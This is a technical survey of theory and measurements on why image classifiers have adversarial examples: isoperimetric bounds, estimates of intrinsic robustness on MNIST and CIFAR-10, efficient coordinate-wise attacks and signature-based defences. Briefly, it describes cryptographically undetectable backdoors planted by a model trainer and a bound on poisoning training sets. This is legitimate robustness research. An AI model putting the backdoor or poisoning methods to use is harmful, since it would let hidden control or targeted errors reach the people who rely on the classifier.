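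For ℓ∞, a short argument gives the exact answer. Any Gaussian vector is its mean plus a linear function of a standard Gaussian vector z. Moving z by a length r changes each pixel by at most r times the standard deviation of that pixel. Let τ be the standard deviation of the most variable pixel. A budget of ε then allows every move of z up to a length of ε/τ, and so

Pr[x ∈ E^ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(err) + ε/τ).

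The two sides are equal when the errors are the inputs for which that one pixel exceeds a threshold. Under ℓ∞, the most variable pixel therefore replaces the widest direction. If all pixels vary equally and independently, τ equals σ. If they all rise and fall together, τ is σ/√p. The ℓ∞ threshold shrinks by the full factor that Dohmatob claims only in this second case.

The resulting budgets are large. If the most variable pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, guaranteeing that half of all inputs are vulnerable requires a budget of 0.58. A budget of 0.5 can already turn any image uniformly grey. At 8/255, the budget that Prescott and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, the guaranteed risk rises only from 1% to 1.4%.

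Dohmatob's simulation seemed to support the smaller threshold because the label affected every feature equally. A good classifier for that task averages the features, so an ℓ∞ attacker can shift them all in the harmful direction at once and gain the full factor of √p. For an arbitrary error set, the critical ℓ∞ budget of his MNIST network would be 2.80σ per pixel instead of 0.10σ.

### Separated classes

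If there is an empty gap between two classes, the dataset as a whole cannot satisfy T2, even if each class does. If the classes overlap slightly, the dataset satisfies T2 for some σ, but that σ is far larger than the σ of either class.

Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes lie on a line, with standard deviation 1 and means at −5 and 5, and f rises steadily from 0 to 1 between −1 and 1 and is constant elsewhere. Almost every input from one class has f = 0 and almost every input from the other has f = 1, so the variance of f is close to ¼. The slope of f is ½ between −1 and 1, where only about 0.003% of inputs fall, and zero elsewhere. For the variance inequality to hold, σ must be at least 178.

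The large σ reflects a real limit on what an attacker can do. Suppose a classifier mislabels only the leftmost 2% of the left class, so its overall error is 1%. With a budget of 5, an attacker can cause errors on nearly all of the left class, which brings the adversarial risk to about 50%. The risk stays there even at a budget of 9, because the right class is too far away. An inequality that treats the two classes as one concentrated distribution cannot describe this plateau with a σ near 1.

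Applying the theorem class by class, as Dohmatob does, avoids the problem only if the classes have no such gaps. Photographs of dogs might form separate groups by breed, pose or setting, and errors in one group would then guarantee nothing about the others. The theorem gives no way to tell how finely a real class must be divided before it applies to each piece.

### Attacks that leave the data manifold

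When the examples lie on a curved surface, Dohmatob's main theorem measures the attacker's budget along that surface. If the attacker may leave the surface, the relevant distance is usually the straight-line one, which is never longer. Any error the attacker could reach along the surface is then still within budget, so the lower bound on adversarial risk still holds. Dohmatob uses this to extend his bound for spheres to ℓ2 attacks.

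On a sphere, the distance along the surface is at most 1.57 times the straight-line distance, but on other surfaces the ratio can be much greater. Consider 28-by-28-pixel images of one white vertical line on black. Sliding the line sideways by one column moves the image an ℓ2 distance of √56 ≈ 7.5, so sliding it across all 28 columns covers a distance of about 202. Yet the straight-line distance from the first image to the last is also 7.5, because only two columns differ. A value of σ measured along this surface would greatly overstate the ℓ2 perturbation an attacker needs.

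Attacks that leave the surface can also exploit errors that ordinary testing cannot detect. Suppose all inputs lie on a flat sheet, and a classifier is right everywhere on the sheet but wrong at every point more than 0.01 away from it. Its test error is zero, but an attacker who can move inputs slightly more than 0.01 succeeds on every input. Concentration doesn't cause this failure, because the misclassified points have zero probability under the data distribution. The theorems still hold for such attacks, but may account for only a small part of the vulnerability.

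A distorted image off the surface may also have no obvious true label, so the corrupted-instance definition suits these attacks better than the error-region one.

### Isoperimetry and the size of a model

Researchers also use isoperimetry as an assumption about data when they ask how large a robust model must be. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness" for smooth functions that fit noisy data. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extended it to classifiers. Both results assume that the data satisfy

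Pr[|f(x) − E f| ≥ t] ≤ 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²))

for every bounded function f that changes by at most L times the distance moved, where d is the dimension and c is a constant. In other words, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. In the notation of the other bounds, σ² is c/d.

The law follows from a counting argument, which in outline has three steps:

1. To fit random noise in the labels, a function must differ noticeably from its average on many of the n training points. For one fixed smooth function, the probability of this is roughly exp(−nd/(cL²)), ignoring constants.
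2. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions.
3. One of those functions is therefore likely to fit the noise only if p is at least of order nd/(cL²).

With c and L fixed, fitting the data smoothly takes about nd parameters, although about n are enough to fit them at all.

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so the smoothness constant L has no useful meaning for it. Rescaling the scores behind those labels changes L without changing any prediction. Von Berg and colleagues replace L with class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. The signed distance to the boundary has L = 1, so isoperimetry applies to it.

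The bound on class stability assumes that every classifier the model can represent has some minimum error rate on the population, for example because the labels are noisy. If the training error falls below that minimum by a fixed margin, then with high probability the class stability is at most of order √(cp/(nd)) when p is large. A model with about as many parameters as training points must therefore have its boundary close to typical inputs, and keeping the boundary at a fixed distance takes about nd parameters. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability rose with network width and followed test accuracy. This is consistent with the bound, which makes size necessary for stability but not sufficient.

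The widest direction weakens this result as well. Suppose the data is scaled to have total variance 1, and the first principal component has a share s of it. Applying the assumption to the position along that component gives s ≤ 4c/d, so c is at least ds/4. The law then requires at most on the order of n/s parameters, instead of nd. If the first component has a tenth of the variance, this is about 10n, ignoring constants, compared with 3,072n for evenly spread data the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

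Mixtures of separated classes are less of a problem for the framework of Von Berg and colleagues, who note that it extends to mixtures of distributions that each satisfy the assumption. A smooth function may take a different value on each class, but it is nearly constant within a class and so still cannot fit the noise. The argument from test error cannot be extended this way, because errors in one class need not be close to inputs in another.

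### Rotations instead of data

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) makes no assumption about the data. Its theorems concern a single fixed input and a network with random weights, and they use concentration of measure on the set of rotations. An attack succeeds if it changes the sign of the network's output.

The input is a list of n vectors of d numbers each, such as the patches of an image. In the simplest case, d is even, and every activation function is odd, which means that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. The proof works as follows:

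1. The distribution of the first layer's weights does not change under rotation. Drawing the weights at random therefore has the same effect as fixing them and rotating all the patches by one random rotation.
2. Reversing the sign of every patch is itself a rotation when d is even, and it reverses the sign of the output. The output is therefore at least zero on half or more of the rotated inputs, and at most zero on half or more.
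3. Rotations are concentrated, so almost every rotated input is close to one where the output has the opposite sign or is zero.

With probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32), where τ is now a free parameter, either the output is exactly zero or a perturbation of relative size

√s·τ/√(d − 2)

changes its sign. Here s is the share of the patches' total squared length that lies along their strongest common direction, so a dominant direction weakens this bound too.

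For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with d = 768. For a probability of 99%, the guaranteed perturbation is √s times 47% of the image's length. That is 3.4% of the length if the patches are equally long and point in completely different directions, which makes s = 1/196, and 47% if the patches are all alike. The theorem does not cover an ordinary convolutional layer that treats each pixel as a vector of three colour values, because d would be odd. Even if it did, the factor √(d − 2) would be only 1.

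A second theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth, in which each layer replaces negative values with zero. It requires enough channels in every layer and gives a slightly weaker probability bound. In the version for odd activations, the layers after the first can have any weights that are independent of the first layer's. Training generally breaks both that independence and the rotational symmetry of the first layer, so neither theorem applies to a trained network.

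## How concentrated image datasets are when measured

A dataset can be concentrated without meeting any of the standard conditions, so photographs may be concentrated even though they fail some of them. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at the University of Virginia and their collaborators published four papers in which they tried to estimate concentration from images.

These papers estimate h(err, ε), the smallest probability that a set of probability at least err can have after it is enlarged by ε. Since h is the lowest possible adversarial risk at that error rate, the highest possible accuracy under attack is 1 − h, which the papers call intrinsic robustness. For Gaussian data, the isoperimetric inequality gives h. For images, nobody knows the distribution or can check every possible set.

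### Why the search must be restricted

Replacing the distribution with a sample and searching for the set of sampled points that grows least fails badly in high dimension because, as with the limits computed from class overlap, the sampled points are far apart. Suppose we draw 30,000 points from a Gaussian in 784 dimensions, pick any 300 of them as the error set and enlarge it by 10σ. No other sampled point falls inside, so the estimate of h from the sample is still 1%, although the true value already exceeds 99% at 5σ. The search has overfitted, because the chosen set depends on where the sampled points happened to fall.

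Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, avoid this by searching only a family of simple sets. Suppose the sample is large enough that, for every set in the family, the share of sampled points inside it is within δ of its true probability, and that the same holds for every enlarged set. Then

h(err − δ, ε) − δ ≤ estimate ≤ h(err + δ, ε) + δ,

where h now covers only sets in the family. The condition on enlarged sets excludes some natural choices. For sets defined by a neural network, for example, nobody has a suitable limit on the complexity of the enlargements. When the researchers tried such sets anyway, the results on training images did not carry over to new ones.

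For ℓ∞ attacks, the candidate set is everything outside a union of T boxes, where a box specifies a range for each pixel. For ℓ2 attacks, it is a union of T balls. Both families stay simple when enlarged and can approximate any set if T is large enough. As T grows, the estimate converges to the true h with probability 1, provided the sample contains at least T⁴ images.

That guarantee is of little use at realistic sample sizes. With 40 boxes and 3,072 pixel values, the inequality in the proof requires more than ten trillion images to bring δ down to one percentage point, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000. The useful evidence comes from held-out data. The researchers find a set using training images, then count how many test images fall in it and in its enlargement. Apart from sampling error and a small bias from choosing T on the test images, these counts give that set's true growth, and h can't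 be larger than that.

### Boxes and balls

An error set that touches a dense cluster of images soon takes in the whole cluster when it grows. The ℓ∞ search therefore tries to keep the error set away from dense clusters:

1. Rank the training images by their distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the densest share q.
2. Divide those images into T clusters and fit a box around each.
3. Enlarge every box by ε. The error set is everything outside the enlarged boxes.
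4. Adjust q until the error set contains the required share of images.

An attacker cannot move an image from one of the original boxes into the error set, so the estimated adversarial risk is the share of images outside those boxes. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best error set grew from 5.9% of test images to 18.1%.

Some overfitting remained. Adding boxes kept lowering the risk on training images, but past a certain number it raised the risk on test images. At 16/255 the search used 75 boxes, and the enlarged set contained 19.8% of training images but 28.8% of test images.

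For ℓ2 attacks, the search places balls one at a time, each centred on a training image, and always chooses the ball whose enlargement adds the fewest images. The table compares the results with half-spaces found by the method of Gilmer and colleagues. Before enlargement, the sets contain about 1% of MNIST test images and 5% of CIFAR-10 test images.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Enlarged union of balls | Enlarged half-space |
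|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| MNIST | 3.16 | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| MNIST | 4.74 | 10.1% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared their ℓ∞ estimates with networks adversarially trained by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, at roughly equal error rates. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network's adversarial risk was 53%, while the best set they found grew to only 29%. On MNIST at 0.3, the figures were much closer, 10.7% and 8.3%, and they concluded that the MNIST network was close to the intrinsic limit. The next paper showed that this conclusion depended on the choice of boxes.

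### Half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with a single half-space, the set that grows least for Gaussian data under ℓ2. For the half-space w·x + b ≤ 0, the ℓ∞ distance from a point outside it is (w·x + b) divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Its enlargement is therefore another half-space, and the images inside can be counted exactly and quickly. A half-space also has few parameters to fit. Guaranteeing an error of one percentage point for CIFAR-10 would take roughly 24 billion images. That is hundreds of times fewer than 40 boxes require, but far more than the dataset contains.

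The distance formula also helps in choosing which half-spaces to try. If the weight is spread evenly over 784 pixels and the squared weights add up to 1, the absolute weights add up to 28, so an attacker who changes each pixel by ε can move w·x by 28ε. If all the weight is on one pixel, the same change moves it by only ε. A slowly growing half-space should therefore lie across a direction that depends on few pixels and along which the data vary a lot. The algorithm starts from each principal component and raises its weights to increasing powers, which gradually shifts the weight onto the largest ones. It keeps the half-space whose enlargement contains the fewest images.

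To check the method, they ran it on 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where the answer is known. With 5% error and a budget of one standard deviation, the true value of h is 25.95%. The half-space search found a set that grew from 5.2% to 26.4%, while the best set from the box search grew from 6.2% to 89.8%. The half-space estimate came within one percentage point of the true value with only about 1,000 samples.

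The Gaussian test favours half-spaces, because they are optimal there. But half-spaces also did much better on images:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes, before and after enlargement | Half-space, before and after enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.11% → 5.89% | 1.24% → 1.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% | 1.27% → 1.98% |
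| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

The same was true of Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. On Fashion-MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the enlarged set contained 18.9% of test images when the original set was made of boxes and 8.0% when it was a half-space.

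One flat boundary does better than dozens of boxes, even though the boxes can approximate far more shapes. Prescott and colleagues explain this by splitting the error of an estimate into three parts: the family of candidate sets may not contain the best set, the sample is finite, and the search may not find the best set in the family. A richer family reduces the first error but tends to increase the other two.

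The MNIST figures also show that digits are very unlike Gaussian data under ℓ∞. Under the exact Gaussian formula, growth from 1.25% to 1.75% at a budget of 0.3 would require a pixel with a standard deviation of about 2.3, but a pixel value's standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. This is probably because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. If the errors are the digits in which a certain pixel is white, a budget of 0.3 is too small for an attacker to add errors by turning that pixel from black to white.

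### What a slowly growing set proves

A set that grows slowly when enlarged gives an upper limit on h, and the error rate is a lower limit because enlarging a set cannot shrink it. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an error rate of 5.2%, h therefore lies between 5.2% and about 6.3%. A better search could lower the upper limit by at most about one percentage point. A theorem that assumes only this error rate can't guarantee an adversarial risk above about 6.3%, whatever the shape of the image distribution.

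This is strong evidence that concentration alone forces very little vulnerability at these budgets, but it doesn't provide a robust classifier. The classifier corresponding to the half-space labels every image outside it correctly and every image inside it incorrectly, so building it would require a perfect classifier to begin with. Prescott and colleagues say that such a classifier may or may not be learnable, and Mahloujifar and colleagues say that finding one might be infeasible.

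The estimates also treat all the classes as one distribution. A half-space that contains 5% of all images need not contain 5% of each class. A half-space containing the brightest images, for instance, might include many aeroplanes against bright skies and hardly any frogs. A classifier with the same error rate in every class could therefore have a higher minimum adversarial risk than the table indicates. Ruling that out would take a separate estimate for each class, with errors required in all of them.

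### Ceilings from image generators

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, approached the problem from the other side. Their theorem gives a lower limit on adversarial risk, and so a ceiling on robustness. It requires a generator for each class i. If nearby latent vectors give images at most L_i times as far apart, except with probability δ, then

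adversarial risk ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ·Φ(Φ⁻¹(errᵢ) + ε/L_i) − δ,

where pᵢ is the share of class i and errᵢ is the error rate on it. This is the Gaussian inequality applied class by class in the latent space, an extension of the approach of Fawzi and colleagues. Separate generators help because images of one class vary less than images of all classes. A single generator for all MNIST digits had an estimated L of 27, compared with 8 to 10 for the digits 0 to 4 separately. With the value of 27, the bound of Fawzi and colleagues was vacuous at every ℓ2 budget below 3.

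They generated two datasets, one of MNIST-style digits and one of ten ImageNet categories at 32 by 32 pixels, and trained robust networks on each. The table gives the highest accuracy under attack and the theorem's upper limit on that accuracy. The limit is for a classifier with an ordinary error of 1.5% for digits and 15% for ImageNet, about the same as the best network's.

| Generated dataset | ℓ2 budget | Best trained network | Ceiling |
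|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| MNIST | 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| MNIST | 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The ceilings are probably too low. To estimate L, the researchers compared each latent vector with 2,000 random neighbours and recorded the greatest stretch, but this can miss the direction in which the stretch is largest. If nearly all the stretch lies along one direction in the 120-dimensional latent space, the greatest stretch found among 2,000 random directions is only about a third of the true maximum. Tripling L would raise the last ceiling in the table from 80.0% to about 83.5%.

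A high ceiling doesn't show that any classifier can reach it. Zhang and colleagues also measured the networks' robustness when the altered image had to be one the generator could produce. This in-distribution robustness was much higher than robustness to arbitrary perturbations, and on the ImageNet categories it came close to the ceiling. This level of robustness is also achievable in principle against all perturbations, since we could correct a network's errors on images outside the generator's range without changing its test error. The measured values may be too high, because the attack searches the latent space and can get stuck.

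They conclude that the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable does not apply to real image distributions. Their results support this only for images from the two generators. But the comparison suggests that many of the networks' failures occur off the manifold, where concentration doesn't explain them.

### Error sets that resemble those of trained classifiers

The set that grows least may not resemble the errors of a real network. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two Gaussian classes whose true labels change at the midpoint between them. They prove that the set that grows least is a half-space on the side of one class farthest from the other. Those inputs should be easy for a trained classifier to label. It is more likely to place its boundary slightly wrong and mislabel inputs near the midpoint.

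The difference can be large. Suppose the class means are 6σ apart and two error sets each contain 1% of all inputs. One set lies at the far end of a class, and the other is a strip beside the true boundary.

| Budget | Adversarial risk, errors at the far end | Adversarial risk, errors beside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 7% | 8% |
| 2σ | 24% | 32% |
| 3σ | 41% | 66% |
| 4σ | 49% | 91% |

Perturbations within these budgets can reach errors at the far end from only one class, so the risk levels off near one half. They can reach errors beside the boundary from both classes.

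To find error sets that are more realistic for photographs, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If an image's official label is "cat", and 90% of people call it a cat and 10% call it a dog, its uncertainty is 0.2. A value of 1 means another label is as popular as the official one, and 2 means everyone agrees on a different label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1.

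Networks tend to misclassify the ambiguous images. For the best robust models of the time, misclassified images had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with below 0.1 for all test images. The average uncertainty of misclassified images also rose as networks became more accurate, because a larger share of the remaining errors were on images that people disagreed about.

They then repeated the search for slowly growing sets, using balls for ℓ2 and cubes for ℓ∞, but accepted only sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. The table gives the resulting robustness estimates on held-out images for an error rate of about 5%.

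| Metric | Budget | Any set | Uncertainty of at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2 | 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

The restriction lowers the estimate more at a higher error rate. With about 8% error and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the estimate falls from 90% to 82%.

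The search gives a lower limit on the maximum robustness at that error rate, so Zhang and Evans claim too much when they describe 82% as the most one can hope for. It found one ambiguous set whose enlargement leaves 82% of images outside it, and a better search might find another that leaves more. The box search overestimated growth in the same way until half-spaces corrected it. The restricted search also has only 5,000 training images, so part of the drop from 90% to 82% may come from the search being harder.

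On the other hand, the restriction is loose because it applies to the average, so a few very ambiguous images can satisfy it for the whole set. If an eighth of the set has an uncertainty of 1 and the rest has 0.05, the average is 0.17. Seven eighths of the errors could then be clear images that no good network would get wrong. The errors that training produces may imply a higher adversarial risk than any estimate in the table, and nobody has measured how much higher.

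A further experiment suggests that the ambiguous images themselves account for few failures. When a robust network could skip the 2% of test images with an uncertainty above 0.7, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Those images can account for at most 2 percentage points of the network's 40.5% error under attack. Other images could still be vulnerable because they are close to ambiguous ones.

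### The share that concentration could explain

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published defences with a standard set of attacks. At the time of the 2021 paper, its best CIFAR-10 model for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had about 8% ordinary error and 66% accuracy under attack, 34 percentage points short of perfect robustness. The table uses Zhang and Evans's estimates to divide that shortfall. Better training can raise robustness without changing the data, so the last column repeats the calculation for a hypothetical network with the same ordinary error and 75% accuracy under attack.

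| Part of the shortfall | Best model in 2021 | Hypothetical network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 8 points | 8 points |
| Further risk from concentration | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Further risk if errors must be ambiguous | at most 8 | at most 8 |
| Remainder | at least 16 | at least 7 |
| Total | 34 points | 25 points |

Concentration could therefore explain at most 2 of the 26 points of shortfall beyond ordinary errors for the 2021 model (about 8%), and at most 2 of the 17 points for the hypothetical network (about 12%). Even if all errors had to meet the ambiguity requirement, nearly half of the 2021 model's total shortfall would remain.

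For MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, the estimated concentration depends heavily on which sets the researchers searched. Madry and colleagues' network had 1.2% ordinary error and 10.7% adversarial risk, a difference of 9.5 points. Concentration could account for up to 7 of those points according to the box estimate, but at most half a point according to the half-space estimate.

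## Whether an attacker can find the nearby errors

The concentration theorems guarantee that an error exists near almost every input, but they don't provide a way to find it. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of random 784-bit strings, flipping 33 well-chosen bits is enough to turn half of all strings into errors, and there are about 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 33 bits. If an attacker had to try them all, the classifier could have an adversarial risk of 50% and still be safe in practice. Much of cryptography relies on a similar limit on computation, since most encryption in use could be broken with unlimited computing time.

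### Choosing the changes one coordinate at a time

When the coordinates of an input are independent, the difficulty of finding nearby errors gives a classifier little protection. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, prove that an attacker can find errors in time polynomial in n and 1/err by changing on the order of √n of the n coordinates. The attacker must be able to sample from the data distribution and test whether any given input is an error, but doesn't need to see inside the classifier.

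The procedure adapts an attack on cryptographic coin-tossing protocols. It goes through the coordinates in order and keeps track of p, the probability of ending in the error set if the coordinates settled so far stay fixed and the rest are random. At the start, p equals err. The attacker picks a threshold τ and treats each coordinate as follows:

1. If some value would raise p by at least τ, use the value that raises it most.
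2. Otherwise, if the actual value would lower p by at least τ, replace it with the best available value, which cannot lower p.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

After the last coordinate nothing random is left, so p is either 0 or 1. The coordinates that the attacker leaves alone move p by less than τ each, and they don't lower it on average, so any fall they cause is typically no more than about τ√n. If τ is well below err/√n, they are very unlikely to drag p down to 0, and the attack ends in an error. Each change leaves p higher by at least τ, on average, than it would otherwise have been. Since p cannot exceed 1, the attacker makes at most about 1/τ changes. The theorem states that raising the risk from err to ρ takes an average of at most

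(2/err)·√(n·ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

changes. The factor 1/err makes this bound weak for accurate classifiers. With 1% error and a target of one half, it exceeds n unless the input has more than about 55,000 coordinates.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed that factor by measuring changes in p as ratios instead of differences. A fixed threshold is too coarse when p is small. If τ is 2 percentage points, a coordinate that cuts p from 1% to zero does not trigger the second rule. In the new procedure, the attacker steps in whenever a value would multiply or divide p by at least e^λ, for some small λ. A fall to zero always triggers this rule, so with exact knowledge of p the attack never fails.

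To count the changes, Etesami and colleagues follow ln p, which must rise from ln(err) to 0. A change adds at least λ to what ln p would otherwise have been, while the random variation in each coordinate lowers ln p by at most λ²/2 on average. Therefore

λ·(average number of changes) − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/err),

and the best choice of λ gives an average of at most √(2n·ln(1/err)).

With 784 coordinates and 1% error, λ is 0.11 and the efficient attacker needs at most 85 changes on average. This is twice the bound of 42 that McDiarmid's inequality gives for an attacker with unlimited computing time. The factor of two also applies to a fixed budget. If we ignore estimation errors, the proof limits the probability of needing k or more changes to exp(−k²/(4n))/err, which is Talagrand's bound for k/2 changes. The efficient attacker can therefore reach a risk of one half with 129 changes and 99% with 170,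 compared with 65 and 85 from Talagrand's inequality.

### What the search costs

Simpler searches fail. Suppose the errors are the strings of 10,000 bits with at most 5,000 ones, and the attacker starts from a string with 5,040. Forty flips are enough if each turns a 1 into a 0, but the chance that 40 random flips all do so is about one in a trillion. Etesami and colleagues prove more generally that if an attacker lists nearby candidates in advance, no list of polynomial length works for every error set that covers half of the space.

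An efficient attacker must therefore also test inputs outside its budget. An attacker who tests only inputs within the budget can stop at the first error. Every answer before that is "not an error", so the answers never affect what to test next, and the attacker could have chosen the whole list in advance. The successful procedure tests random continuations, most of which are far from the original input, to learn which coordinates matter.

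The number of tests is polynomial but large. Estimating a probability of 1% to within a twentieth of its value takes about 40,000 random continuations. Doing this for both values of each of 784 bits takes roughly 60 million tests. The proof requires far more precise estimates. For a 99% success rate, their relative error must be below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would take more than 10²⁰ continuations per estimate.

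Under the error-region definition, each test also requires the true label of an artificial input. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody assume the attacker can look up this label. They point out that their method also works for the prediction-change definition, where the attacker needs only the classifier's outputs.

The main obstacle for photographs is that their pixels are not independent. Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to sequences in which each item depends on the earlier ones, but in that setting the attacker changes items while the sequence is still being produced, and later items adapt to the changes. This fits a protocol in which participants speak in turn. In an image, a few such changes could produce a picture that differs from the original in most of its pixels. Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

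The guarantee is also weaker for Euclidean distance. With 1% error on Gaussian data, half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the dimension. The efficient procedure is only guaranteed to find errors within a distance of order n^(1/4)·σ, up to logarithmic factors, because it replaces about √n coordinates instead of changing all of them slightly. In 3,072 dimensions, it replaces at most 168 coordinates on average. If 168 coordinates each move by √2·σ, the typical difference between two samples, the total distance is about 18σ, or 23% of the typical distance between two inputs. Etesami and colleagues acknowledge that this result isn't optimal.

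These theorems assume an attacker who can only test inputs, but real attackers often know more. When Gilmer and colleagues used gradients to attack networks trained on the two spheres, the errors they found were, on average, about as close as their theorem guarantees for the networks' error rates. The nearby errors were easy to find in those networks, but the experiment doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed against every possible error set.

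### Inputs that carry a signature

Computational hardness can protect a classifier on some tasks. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start with any task that already has an accurate but fragile classifier and add a digital signature to every input. A digital signature is a short string computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but cryptographers believe forging a signature for a new message is infeasible without the secret key.

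Each input in the new task consists of the original input x, a signature of x, and the public key. The new classifier checks the signature and, if it is valid, gives the old classifier's label for x. Otherwise it reports tampering, which counts as a successful defence if the input was altered and as an error if it wasn't.

An attacker who changes x must also forge a valid signature for the new version. The attacker could try to replace the public key with one whose secret key they know. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would require changing a fixed fraction of the encoded bits, which is more than the budget allows. They also generate new keys for every input, so the classifier needs no information beyond the input.

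An attacker with unlimited time can find a nearby input that the old classifier gets wrong and then try every possible signature until one is valid. The signature is short, so this attacker needs only a slightly larger perturbation budget to fool the new classifier as often as the old one. Against efficient attackers, the new classifier's adversarial risk is at most negligibly higher than its ordinary risk, even when they can change a number of bits proportional to the length of the key.

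Garg and colleagues also construct a task in which the classifier must always choose one of two labels. The inputs contain many copies of the signature, so an attacker cannot spoil them all. The adversarial risk is almost zero against efficient attackers and about one half against unlimited ones. In another construction, every classifier that an efficient learner can produce fails against unlimited attackers, but some classifier withstands all efficient attackers.

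This is consistent with the efficient attacks on independent coordinates, because a signature depends on the rest of the input. It also shows that, if secure signatures exist, those attacks cannot extend to every distribution.

The tasks are artificial, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. A camera could sign its photographs to prevent changes to x after signing, but this would not make the underlying classifier less fragile. The camera would also sign a photograph of a road sign that someone had altered with stickers.

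They also prove a converse for data that can be sampled efficiently. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, then one can efficiently generate logic puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. A defence that relies on its errors being hard to find therefore has to be based on a hard computational problem. The failure of existing attacks is weak evidence that a defence meets this requirement.

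### Hidden errors and guarantees against every attacker

Computational hardness can also help the attacker. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, in which someone who trains a classifier for a client can plant a backdoor that lets them control its output with tiny changes to the input. They can then find nearby errors easily, while cryptography makes it infeasible for the client to detect that the backdoor exists.

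Lange and colleagues give a learning algorithm for Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1, and its guarantee holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The guarantee is stated relative to opt, the lowest ordinary error of any classifier that, for every distance r, has at most Kr of the probability within r of its decision boundary. The classifier the algorithm produces has an adversarial risk of at most opt plus a constant times Kr against perturbations of size up to r.

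The running time is about d^(1/r²) in d dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. For r = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, that is around 10³⁴⁹ steps, so the guarantee currently has no practical use for image-sized data.

Their work also shows why errors can be hard to find even for an attacker who knows the classifier fully. The algorithm bases its labels on a polynomial, and computing the largest and smallest values of a polynomial within a given distance of an input is NP-hard in the worst case. Lange and colleagues avoid this computation by learning upper and lower limits on those values. The attacks on independent coordinates also avoid the difficulty, because they only need to succeed on most random inputs and don't have to find the nearest error.

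### Replacing training examples

Training examples are usually assumed to be independent, which is a poor assumption for pixels, so Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the enlargement argument to whole training sets. They treat a set of m examples as a string of m coordinates and measure distance by the number of examples that differ. They then enlarge the set of all training sets that lead to some undesirable result, such as a classifier that mislabels a particular test input.

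Suppose the mistake occurs for 1% of random training sets of 50,000 examples. By McDiarmid's inequality, an attacker with unlimited computing time can then cause it by replacing an average of at most 339 examples, or 0.7% of the set. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because the replacements come from training sets that contain only correctly labelled examples.

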